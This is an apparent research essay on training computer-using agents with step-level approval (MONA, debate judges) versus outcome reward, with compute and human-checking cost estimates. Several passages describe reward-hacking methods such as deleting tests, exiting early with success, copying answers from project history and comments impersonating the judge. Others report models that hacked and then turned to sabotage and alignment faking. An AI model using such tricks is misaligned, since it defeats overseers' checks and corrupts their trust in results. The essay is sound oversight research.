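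If one proposed email in a million is useful, and the judge wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others, it approves about a thousand useless emails along with the useful one. But each update compares only a handful of actions that the agent proposes. If one of eight candidates is useful, the same judge approves a useless one on fewer than one screen in a hundred. This second case is more realistic at the start of training, because a language model has learned from people who wanted their projects to succeed, and many of its proposals are sensible. Long training on the judge's approval could move the agent towards whichever emails impress the judge most.

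It is also easier to give the judge the agent's knowledge than Byrnes assumes, at least when the agent is a language model. The agent's weights don't change during a task, so whatever it has found out about the aeroplane is in the text and screenshots it has received, and the judge can read the same record. The judge could even see more than the agent. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and the research group Xlang Lab, keeps at most 20 screenshots and replaces older ones with placeholder text, but a developer could store the originals for the judge. However, judges overlook details when they read many screenshots together. The agent may also have learned things in earlier attempts that are now stored only in its weights, which is a reason to make the judge a copy of the agent.

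Byrnes had future brain-like systems in mind, not language models, and anticipated this kind of reply. Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the models of the time, because they were not very good at figuring things out, and also worried that all the objections might have good answers.

### The $225 laser standard

In Byrnes's next example, an agent is trying to make a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It proposes to buy the American national standard for laser safety for $225 because it isn't certain how to calculate the legal intensity limit. The purchase is worthwhile only if the agent really is uncertain, which the judge can't check.

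The judge could be wrong if it uses its own uncertainty to estimate the agent's. The agent may have worked out the answer during the project, or the judge may know it only because it had more time to think. Byrnes concludes that the agent would learn to gather information that looks useful to the judge, which may differ from the information the agent needs.

*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Venus Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a judge that labels each action as correct, exploratory, ineffective or incorrect. The judge labels an action exploratory if the agent says it is unsure but makes a reasonable attempt, such as trying an unfamiliar menu. An agent rewarded for avoiding the "incorrect" label could therefore learn to say it is unsure before a click that might be wrong.

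An outcome reward doesn't require anyone to know what the agent knows. Some training tasks in *Qwen-CUA* leave out a necessary detail, which a simulated user supplies only if the agent asks. The reward depends on the final state of the computer, so an agent that guesses wrongly fails, while one that asks can succeed. But if questions carry no penalty, this reward doesn't discourage needless ones. It also wouldn't discourage a needless $225 purchase unless the developer deducted the price from the reward. A judge that scores each action can give a low score to a question that the user's instruction already answers.

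A developer could also test the agent's uncertainty directly. Before judging the purchase, the supervisor could give several copies of the agent the same history and ask each for the intensity limit. If their answers differed, the agent probably wouldn't know the limit. Under MONA the agent would gain nothing by preparing for this test in earlier steps, though it could still write something misleading in the proposal itself. The problem is smaller for most computer work, because looking something up takes only a click or two and the judge can be generous.

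### Move 37

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder to experts. After the game they recognised the move, the 37th of the second game, as brilliant. A judge with ordinary expert knowledge would have marked it down, and an agent trained on that judge's approval would have learned not to play it. Byrnes takes this to mean that the agent can't use any understanding of the world that its supervisor lacks. Thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss but not remove it.

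Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this. They write that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. But they reply that Go is unusual because its reward is exactly what the designers want. When a computer-using agent earns a high reward in a way that nobody understands, it may have found a better method or a flaw in the reward, and people often can't tell which. MONA gives up both, though the agent can still learn a strategy that no person would have thought of, as long as it can explain why the strategy should work.

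In theory, enough rounds of training with accurate evaluations would recover the lost moves and reach the best possible play. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent can improve on its supervisor in one round, and Kokotajlo's idea of using copies of the agent as judges would make each improved agent the supervisor for the next round. But AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from the results of games, and approval excludes that kind of information.

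Ordinary computer work probably contains few equivalents of move 37, because people designed the software for other people to understand, but it does contain actions whose value is hard to see in advance. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that trains computer-using agents, describes tasks that depend on an unfamiliar command, a hidden prerequisite or a sequence whose effect is clear only once somebody tries it. The NorthCUA team lets an agent explore such a task and has a model write instructions based on what worked. After another agent has tested the instructions, the team provides them for later attempts. A judge could read the same instructions and would then recognise the useful command. Its approval would then depend indirectly on results, but only on those from earlier attempts, recorded in a form that people can read.

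### Letting the supervisor act

Byrnes's examples are all actions that are harder to judge than to propose. Farquhar and colleagues expect actions that are easier to judge to be more common, since evaluating a plan is usually easier than devising and carrying it out. A participant in the online discussion of MONA pointed out that when judging is harder, the method is useless, because the agent's proposals don't help the supervisor. Heath expects a good approval signal to be hard to construct in medicine and driving, where people would most want one.

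If judging actions were no easier than proposing them, the developer could skip the training and let the supervisor choose the actions. Another participant suggested testing this by comparing a MONA agent with its own supervising model on the same tasks. The supervising model could see the results of its actions and undo bad ones, and the participant thought it probably wouldn't hack the reward more than the MONA agent would. The participant also thought training might teach the MONA agent to pick whatever the supervisor would have picked, to take actions that seem impressive but are useless, or to find useful actions that the supervisor would not have thought of.

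Shah answered that the agents' scores on the true measure had risen during training, which points to the last of these. The starting score is what the model achieves without training, so if the agent and supervisor are the same model, any rise means the agent has become better than its supervisor would have been.

This is suggestive, but the agents were also learning from results. In the coding task, the judge's score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code, which came mostly from running the code. The judge was also stronger than the agent, because only the agent was told to act as a bad programmer. Shah was willing to bet that a powerful model without much training in code would improve similarly without that instruction, because checking one test is easy.

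A clearer experiment would need a third system, in which the untrained agent proposes several actions and the judge picks one. All three systems would attempt the same tasks, and a check not used in training would determine which attempts succeeded.

| Result for the trained agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse than the judge acting alone | The agent learned to impress the judge, or learned too little |
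| Equal to the judge acting alone | The agent learned to copy the judge, which is useful only if it is cheaper to run |
| Better than the judge alone, but equal to the judge picking from the untrained agent's proposals | Judging is easier than proposing, and training made the judge unnecessary at run time |
| Better than both | Training found good actions that the untrained agent rarely proposed |

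For computer use, the nearest evidence is that PRO-CUA's agents improved when a model of their own size judged them.

In the same discussion, a participant proposed a compromise in which a stronger model gives advice and a weaker but more trusted model takes the actions. The stronger model earns reward when the weaker one likes its advice. Shah replied that if the weaker model is also trained to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept all the advice and stop constraining the stronger one. Biddulph added that if the weaker model isn't trained, the stronger one will learn to answer its questions in advance, and the arrangement becomes much the same as MONA.

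Some developers already let the supervisor supply actions, which is sensible when the supervisor can identify the right action. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance collected some of its training data by having people watch its agent work and either accept one of its suggested actions or replace it with a better one. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent that learned partly by imitating a verifier's corrections to its actions.

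### Reward hacking since January 2025

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first monitor their agents more closely and patch the reward whenever they found a hack. Shah gave another reason, which was that serious reward hacking was still rare.

That is no longer true, at least for coding agents. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites 2025 and 2026 publications by leading AI companies showing that reward hacking can emerge while they train models for release. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known methods, including deleting the tests, exiting early with a success status and recovering the correct solution from a later version of the project left in its history.

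*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during one training run. One popular environment exposed the task's solution in the project's history, and another included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Some of the fixes repaired broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of hacks. The Avalon team had audited the environments before the run, but found that they were only really tested once increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward.

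Outcome reward can spread a rare hack quickly. Suppose a coding task is too hard for the agent, and one of eight attempts copies the answer from the project's history. That attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, while each of the seven honest failures has −0.125. *SimHack* (2026) describes researchers repeatedly finding a hack, blocking it and watching for the next one. It gives a method for predicting when detectable hacking will begin, so that developers can change the training tasks beforehand. The method's median error was 11.3 percent in its coding experiments.

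MONA would help prevent some of these hacks. Under outcome reward, the command that searches the project's history gets credit when the copied solution passes the tests. Under MONA, it gets only the judge's score for that command, which would be low if the judge saw no need for the search. But engineers often read a project's history for good reasons, so the judge might approve the search, and it might then approve the copied solution because the code is correct. MONA doesn't protect against exiting early with a success status, because that hack takes only one step.

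The original advice also depended on patching, which Farquhar and colleagues say works only if somebody notices the hack and finds a fix that doesn't break the agent, and the developer can replace the agent before it does serious damage. The Avalon team's fixes mostly meet these conditions, because a leaked answer in a test environment harms nobody and is easy to remove once found.

As *Avalon-M1* notes, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to hack real coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned. If this is common, a developer can't assume that a model which cheats on tests will behave well elsewhere. The case for MONA is therefore stronger than it was in January 2025, but this evidence comes almost entirely from coding and doesn't show how often agents that click and type learn multi-step hacks.

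### The rewards that developers disclose

Kokotajlo asked why companies weren't already using the scheme if it worked. Published reports show that most developers of computer-using agents reward results. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes an agent that ByteDance trained mainly on whether the final outcome was correct. A script checked the result in games, and in research tasks a language model compared the agent's answer with a reference answer. The training algorithm passed credit back to earlier actions, and ByteDance occasionally added rewards for correct formatting and penalties for length.

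The 2026 reports describe much larger efforts of the same kind. The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks whose results a program can check and ran them on tens of thousands of simulated computers. The team gave everything the agent wrote during an attempt the same advantage and avoided hand-designed rewards for single steps. NorthCUA's agents also receive one reward per attempt, from a program that checks the result. *SCALECUA* (2026), by Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, describes more than 24,000 checkable tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the field is moving towards rewards based on evidence from the software.

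The survey also warns that very frequent rewards lead to reward hacking. This is less of a worry under MONA, because the agent gains nothing by prolonging a task to collect more rewards.

Ant Group is the exception among these developers. Before the software carries out an action, the judge in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* labels it using only the task, the current screenshot, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning. The Venus Team chose this so that the judge could intervene in time and events outside the agent's control wouldn't affect the label. One stage of training then applies RL to individual steps. This is close to Kokotajlo's sketch, but results still matter, because the team also combines the labels into a verdict on the whole attempt and uses other models to check whether the agent completed the task.

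The larger UI-Venus-2 model, with 27 billion parameters, completes 80.5 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard desktop test. Qwen-CUA, with 397 billion parameters, completes 86.2 percent. The models differ in too many other ways for this gap to measure how much step-level training hurts performance, but the results show that an agent trained partly on single steps can be competitive.

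*Qwen-CUA* also gives some idea of how much an agent's ability depends on outcome reward. In the final round of training, RL raised the agent's score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. Most of its skill had already come from general training and demonstrations, so a developer who replaced this stage with training on approval would risk only that gain. But the gain understates how much outcome reward contributed, because the team had used models from earlier rounds of RL to improve the demonstrations.

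All these reports come from Chinese developers, so they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. They do suggest an answer to Kokotajlo, which is that developers can check many computer tasks automatically and have little reason to accept a weaker agent as long as the checks are reliable. The checks are also improving. Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge, an earlier automatic judge of whole attempts, wrongly accepted at least 22 percent of failures, while their own judge accepts almost none.

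Farquhar and colleagues hope that a coalition of developers might one day settle for agents that are good enough and safer, but they call this a gamble. A company would find it hard to join such a coalition if it expected its competitors to keep using outcome reward.

The loss is smallest where no program can check the result, because the alternative to approval is then also a model's opinion, formed after the attempt. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 itself judge whether each attempt succeeded, using the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots. If an agent tidying an inbox deletes the wrong folder at action 20 of 100, those screenshots may show a tidy inbox, leaving the agent's own text as the only evidence of the mistake. A judge that scored each action in advance would have scored the deletion while the folder was still on the screen.

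## Compute and human labour

Judging every action takes far more work than running a program once to check the result. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the supervisor also writes a thousand tokens for each one the agent writes. Whether a developer could afford this depends mainly on how many steps the agent needs, how much the supervisor reads and how many steps get a full debate.

### A formula for the cost

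A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. (Many large models activate only some of their parameters for any one token.) The supervisor's work therefore comes to about

2 × P × N × k × (W + R) operations

P is the number of active parameters in the models that debate and judge, N is the number of steps, and k is the number of candidates they score at each step. For each candidate, they generate W tokens and process R input tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because it also requires a backward pass to calculate the update. The formula somewhat underestimates the compute for long histories because it omits the operations that relate each token to all the earlier ones.

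Kokotajlo imagined 10<sup>12</sup> basic actions of ten tokens each, so the agent would write 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At 10,000 tokens per debate, debating every action would take 10<sup>16</sup> tokens. Kokotajlo gave no model size. If, for illustration, every model had 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, writing the debates would take 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Training the agent on its own tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 330 times fewer.

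The debates alone would take 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, over twenty times as many as most Claude models released in 2026 took in total. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of those models took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a later clarification that this includes RL. The assumed size of the debaters may be low. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, and debaters of that size would need 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

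Shah's larger steps require far less compute. With a hundred actions per step, there are 10<sup>10</sup> debates, which use 10<sup>14</sup> tokens and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is still three times the compute needed to train the agent on its own tokens, but well within the budget of a large developer. However, larger steps are less safe because they give the agent more room for single-step hacks.

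### What the models have to read

The debaters and the judge must read the instruction, the history and the screen. If these come to 20,000 tokens and each of the three roles reads them separately, each debate involves reading 60,000 tokens and writing 10,000. Both totals then rise sevenfold, to 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations with a debate for every action and 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> with one for every hundred actions.

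A developer can avoid much of this computation by caching, or storing a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. If one model plays all three roles, it can process the 20,000 tokens once per debate, which reduces the total from seven times the compute used for writing to three times. Successive steps also share most of their history. If the model has to process only one new screenshot at each action, and a screenshot takes an illustrative 1,000 tokens, reading adds only a tenth to the compute used for writing. A model can't use results stored by a model with different weights, so separately trained debaters would each have to process the history. This favours using copies of one model, although copies tend to miss the same mistakes.

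Reading also limits how much compute larger steps save. A step of a hundred actions produces a hundred new screenshots, or 100,000 tokens, so even with good caching the supervisor processes 110,000 tokens per step, compared with 11,000 for a single action. There are a hundredth as many debates, but each takes ten times as much compute, so the total falls only tenfold, from 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A judge that examines only selected screenshots, as SeekJudge does, would save more but might overlook the one that matters.

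Kokotajlo's 10<sup>13</sup> tokens cover only what the agent writes, but it also has to read the screens. At 1,000 tokens per screenshot, a trillion actions involve 10<sup>15</sup> tokens of images. Training on them takes about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times as many as training on the actions alone. A run of a trillion actions would be unusually large by 2026 standards even if the supervision took no compute. The debates would take about three times as much compute as training the agent, rather than the 330 times found by counting only the actions.

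### Several candidates, in dollars

Comparing eight candidates on each screen multiplies the supervisor's work by eight. If none of the supervisor's reading is cached, the total becomes 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations for single actions, or 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> for steps of a hundred actions.

The agent's eight proposed actions will often include duplicates. In the restaurant example, only five of its eight proposals on the home page were different, so five debates would have been enough. Skipping duplicates works only if the judge ignores the agent's explanations, which will usually differ even when the actions are the same.

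With larger steps, the eight candidates also add to the cost of running the agent, because the software has to carry out all eight versions of a hundred-action step before the judge can score them. A developer who moves from single clicks to large steps therefore spends less on debates but more on computers to run the agent.

If a processor sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and costs $2 an hour, one dollar buys 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The speed and price are illustrative, and probably optimistic for writing, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses the processor less efficiently than reading.

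| Work | Operations | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the agent on its own 10<sup>13</sup> tokens | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $8 million |
| Training it on the screenshots | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $830 million |
| A debate for each action, writing only | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | $2.8 billion |
| The same with uncached reading | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | $19 billion |
| The same with eight candidates | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | $160 billion |
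| A debate for each hundred actions, writing only | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $28 million |
| The same with uncached reading | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $190 million |
| The same with eight candidates | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | $1.6 billion |

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Writing a trillion debates would cost more than a quarter of that sum. The most expensive version in the table would cost as much as all the company's compute for about four years at the same rate. A company of this size could afford every version with large steps, though $1.6 billion is a lot to spend on supervision.

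### How many actions the agent needs

The total cost scales with the number of actions, and the figure of one trillion is Kokotajlo's guess for a general-purpose agent. PRO-CUA (He et al.) trained its agents on at most 51,200 screens, about twenty million times fewer. If it had scored eight candidate actions per screen, each with a 10,000-token debate between models of 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, writing the debates would have taken 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. This would have cost about $1,100 at the assumed price, or $8,000 with uncached reading included.

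A research group could afford to run Kokotajlo's full scheme on a small agent today, so cost doesn't explain why nobody has published such an experiment. Cost might still explain why no company has trained a general-purpose agent this way.

A useful agent would need more than 51,200 screens, but perhaps far fewer than a trillion. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two agents with outcome reward on 10,858 tasks. The smaller agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.5 to 62.1 percent, and the larger one's from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. At eight attempts per task and 50 actions per attempt, both illustrative figures, one pass through the tasks would involve about 4.3 million actions. Writing a debate about each action would cost about $12,000, or $84,000 with uncached reading.

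### Cheaper supervision

The easiest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller judge that writes less. An illustrative judge with 4 billion parameters that writes 500 tokens per action needs 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations to write them, 500 times fewer than the debate. Over a trillion actions, the writing takes 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than training the agent on its own tokens. If the judge also reads 20,000 uncached tokens before each verdict, the total rises to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, nearly all of it from reading, so good caching would save more computation here than a shorter answer.

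A small judge can work almost as well as a larger one, at least for a small agent. In PRO-CUA, a judge with 4 billion parameters trained the agent about as well as GPT-5-mini did. But a developer can't keep the same small judge indefinitely, because an agent that becomes more capable than its judge gets better at earning rewards for bad actions.

Another option is to let the small judge score everything and hold a debate only when it is unsure, for example when its eight samples disagree. If this happens on 5 percent of actions, a trillion actions take

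10<sup>12</sup> × (4 × 10<sup>12</sup> + 0.05 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This is about a nineteenth of the compute needed to debate everything. Debates still account for 96 percent of the smaller total, so reducing the small judge's compute further would save little.

This design is weak because it holds debates where the judge has doubts, while an agent exploits a judge where the judge is confidently wrong. Training may push the agent towards such actions. If the opponent in a debate usually lowers the score, actions that look too obvious to debate will earn more on average, and the agent will learn to make its actions look obvious. The developer can counter this by also debating a random one in a thousand of the actions about which the judge was sure. This adds only about 2 percent to the cost and gives an estimate of how often the judge is confidently wrong.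 Payments, deletions and messages to other people should probably be debated however sure the judge is, since one such mistake can do more harm than thousands of wasted clicks.

A third design replaces most of the debates with a model trained to predict their verdicts. Biddulph's scheme includes such a model, and Irving and colleagues suggested training one to predict human verdicts. Suppose the developer runs 100 million debates, one for every 10,000 actions, and trains a model with 4 billion parameters on the results. The debates take 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the small model then processes 1,000 new tokens per action and generates none, it uses another 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is about 1/240 of the computation needed to debate every action, and roughly the amount needed to train the agent on its own tokens.

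But the predictor isn't given the debaters' arguments. In the example of the $40 deposit, the judge rejected the payment after the opponent quoted the word "non-refundable". A model given only the screen has to detect the word and its importance without that help. It may learn to do this from enough similar debates, but it will do worse on pages unlike any in its training data, which is where the debate was most useful. The agent will also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as Beigi and colleagues' language models did with their reward model. The developer therefore has to keep running new debates about the agent's current behaviour and retraining the predictor on them.

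Finally, the developer could score only a random sample of the steps. Under MONA this is easy, because a step without a score doesn't change the agent. Random sampling introduces no bias, but scoring one step in a hundred takes a hundredth of the scoring work and gives the agent a hundredth as much to learn from. This is sensible when successive screens are so similar that most of the scores would be redundant. If each screen took a lot of time or compute to reach, sampling wastes that effort, and the developer should instead score more candidate actions per screen.

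No published experiment appears to have tried selective debate or a predictor of debate verdicts on a computer-using agent, so these savings are calculated rather than measured. They don't account for any loss in the quality of supervision.

### The price of outcome reward

Outcome reward needs hardly any supervision, but it needs many complete attempts, which researchers call rollouts. Computer-use rollouts are slow because ordinary software has to start, load pages and respond to every action. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports an average of about five minutes per rollout. Some rollouts in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) lasted more than 40 minutes, so its training program updates the agent on finished rollouts without waiting for the slow ones.

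The computers that run the software are cheap compared with those that run the models. In *CUA-Universe*, each virtual desktop needs four processor cores and no graphics processor, so a server with 128 cores can run 32 desktops at once. At that rate, 10,000 rollouts take just over a day. *MintAct* (2026) describes larger desktops, each with ten cores and 40 gigabytes of memory. The same server could run twelve of these if it had enough memory.

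Running a large model through all these attempts is the expensive part. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 virtual machines, and their two training runs took 23,040 and 61,440 GPU-hours, mostly for rollouts. At $2 per GPU-hour, the runs cost about $46,000 and $123,000, or between $4 and $11 per task. Redwood Research gives a higher estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task for hard software engineering tasks, based on 100 to 1,000 long rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. One reader thought this estimate too low and argued for about 10,000 rollouts, which would raise the cost to between $1,000 and $10,000 per task.

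Under the assumptions above, one debate costs about a third of a cent to write, or two cents with uncached reading. A thirty-click booking with eight candidates at each click therefore costs between $0.67 and $4.70 to supervise. The booking takes only a few minutes, but supervising it costs as much as several long rollouts at Redwood Research's prices. With the small judge, the writing for the whole booking costs about a tenth of a cent.

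Training on approval requires fewer rollouts than training on outcomes. For the booking, eight attempts take 240 executed actions and yield eight outcome scores, while a single attempt of thirty actions can yield 240 approval scores. On the 10,858 tasks in *CUA-Gym*, approval would require one live attempt per task instead of eight, with the same 4.3 million debates. The debates would cost up to $84,000, about as much as the developer might save on rollouts. At this scale, full debate on every action would therefore cost about as much as training on outcomes, and a single small judge would cost much less.

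*WM-R1* (2026) provides some experimental support for the saving. It compares methods for training phone-using agents on the same 2,000 tasks and the same hardware. A method that needs a live Android simulator took about 36.5 GPU-hours, while one that learned from recorded attempts took 7.8. A third, in which a model predicted how the phone would respond, took 11.2. The methods differ in other ways, but the nearly fivefold difference between the first two suggests that live interaction accounts for a large part of the GPU time.

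The gap is narrowing. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a way to reuse software that is already running instead of preparing a fresh copy for every attempt. This raised attempts per second by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also found that their agents learned by themselves to send several actions in one turn, which shortened attempts by 33 to 45 percent. An approval-trained agent might do the same if its judge allowed it. It would then need fewer evaluations, but its steps would become larger without the developer having chosen that.

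Collecting a trillion actions through live interaction would be a problem under either method. At 60 actions and five minutes per attempt, the 2,000 virtual machines in *CUA-Gym* would need about 79 years. Scoring eight candidate actions per screen would cut that to about ten years, since only one in eight would have to run.

### What one attempt can teach

A more fundamental argument against outcome reward is that it yields little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares RL with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Late in pretraining, each token still gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A reward for success or failure gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning problems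 that take over 10,000 tokens, and less than 0.000001 for agent tasks that take a million.

An attempt yields a full bit only if the agent succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is p, the information is

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

An agent that completes 21 percent of its bookings gets about 0.74 bits of information from each attempt, while one that completes one in 800 gets about 0.014. For this reason, *MintAct* made eight attempts at each candidate task before training and favoured tasks with a success rate near 50 percent.

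Based on SeekJudge's error rates on CUAStepBench, each verdict provides roughly 0.07 bits of information about whether an action was correct. For a booking that takes thirty actions, the total is about two bits, only twice the maximum from checking the result. A judge that approves half of all actions gives the agent one bit per action, or thirty for the booking, but this is information about the judge's opinion.

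The comparison therefore depends on the length of the task. For the booking, an agent that writes 300 tokens of actions gets up to one bit from the final check, while debates about the thirty actions would take 300,000 tokens to provide about two. Outcome reward is clearly the better value. Now take a task of 1,000 steps on which the agent writes a million tokens. The final check still provides at most one bit, but the judge's verdicts provide about 70. Debates about every step would add ten million tokens, which leaves about six bits per million tokens, and a single judge that writes 500 tokens per step would provide nearly 50 per million. (This supposes that a judge is as accurate on long tasks as on short ones, which is unlikely.)

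Ord warns that such figures are upper limits, and that some bits are worth more than others. This difference matters here because the bit from a reliable final check measures what the developer wants. A judge also repeats its mistakes, so the agent can't learn about an error that the judge never notices, even from a thousand verdicts. Ord adds that rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. *CUA-Gym* already rewards partial success, using programs that divide each task into smaller criteria and give a score between 0 and 1.

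Ord also argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gives poor returns on extra compute. He finds from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at run time typically takes 10,000 times more RL training. If so, letting a judge think for longer may be a cheaper way to improve it than training it further. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how RL scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The results come from models trained on outcomes, so they don't show how approval training would scale.

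### Human checks

People could never score a trillion actions, but they can check a sample. If they check one step in a million and spend five minutes on each, a run of 10<sup>12</sup> steps requires a million checks, which take about 83,000 hours, or 42 people working for a year. A run of 10<sup>10</sup> steps requires 10,000 checks, which take about 830 hours, or one person working for five months. At an illustrative $50 an hour, the checks would cost $4.2 million for the larger run and $42,000 for the smaller one.

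Neither sum is large next to the cost of the debates. A million checks is not many more than the roughly 800,000 step labels OpenAI collected for its mathematics experiment in 2023. A developer who could spend $2.8 billion on writing debates could spend another $280 million on human labour to check about one step in 15,000.

But five minutes may be too little. A debate of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. If the checkers read every debate in their sample, the larger run would take 500,000 hours of reading. For a step of a hundred actions, five minutes leaves three seconds per action. Rosset and colleagues found that people disagree about what good work on a computer is, so a developer who wants reliable verdicts may also need two or three people for each step.

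Outcome reward also requires human labour. Wang and colleagues report that writing one task by hand, with its starting state and a program to check the result, takes hours of expert effort. If each took three hours, their 10,858 training tasks would have taken about 33,000 hours. They had AI agents write the tasks instead. One agent prepared the computer, and another wrote the checking program without seeing how the first had done it. Approval training does not need these programs, but it still needs tasks and safe copies of software. The developer also needs some reliable checks on results to test whether the finished agent works.

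How much checkers can learn from a sample of one in a million depends on what they are looking for. Training makes a successful exploit more common, so the tricks an agent learns for fooling its judge should soon be easy to find. A trick found in 1 percent of steps will probably show up in 300 random checks, which take only 25 hours. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, about 90 percent of solutions eventually contained comments that impersonated the judge, so the first few checks would have been enough to find them.

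Rare harm is much harder to find this way. If a harmful action occurs m times and people check a fraction f of all actions, they miss every instance with probability (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>. When f is one in a million, the action has to occur about three million times for them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the trillion actions included a thousand as bad as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the checkers would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing any of them. To reach 95 percent by random sampling, they would have to check three billion actions, which would take 250 million hours.

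The developer could catch more harmful actions with the same labour by choosing which actions people check. A model could pick out the 100 million riskiest of the trillion actions, such as payments, deletions and submitted forms, and people could check one in a hundred of these, which is still a million checks. If all thousand harmful actions are among the 100 million, the checkers should see about ten. But the sample now depends on the model's risk ratings, which could miss harmful actions that look ordinary, such as the false tip, sent through a public website's form that any visitor could submit. Some checks should therefore still be drawn at random from all trillion actions, even though each is much less likely to find harm.
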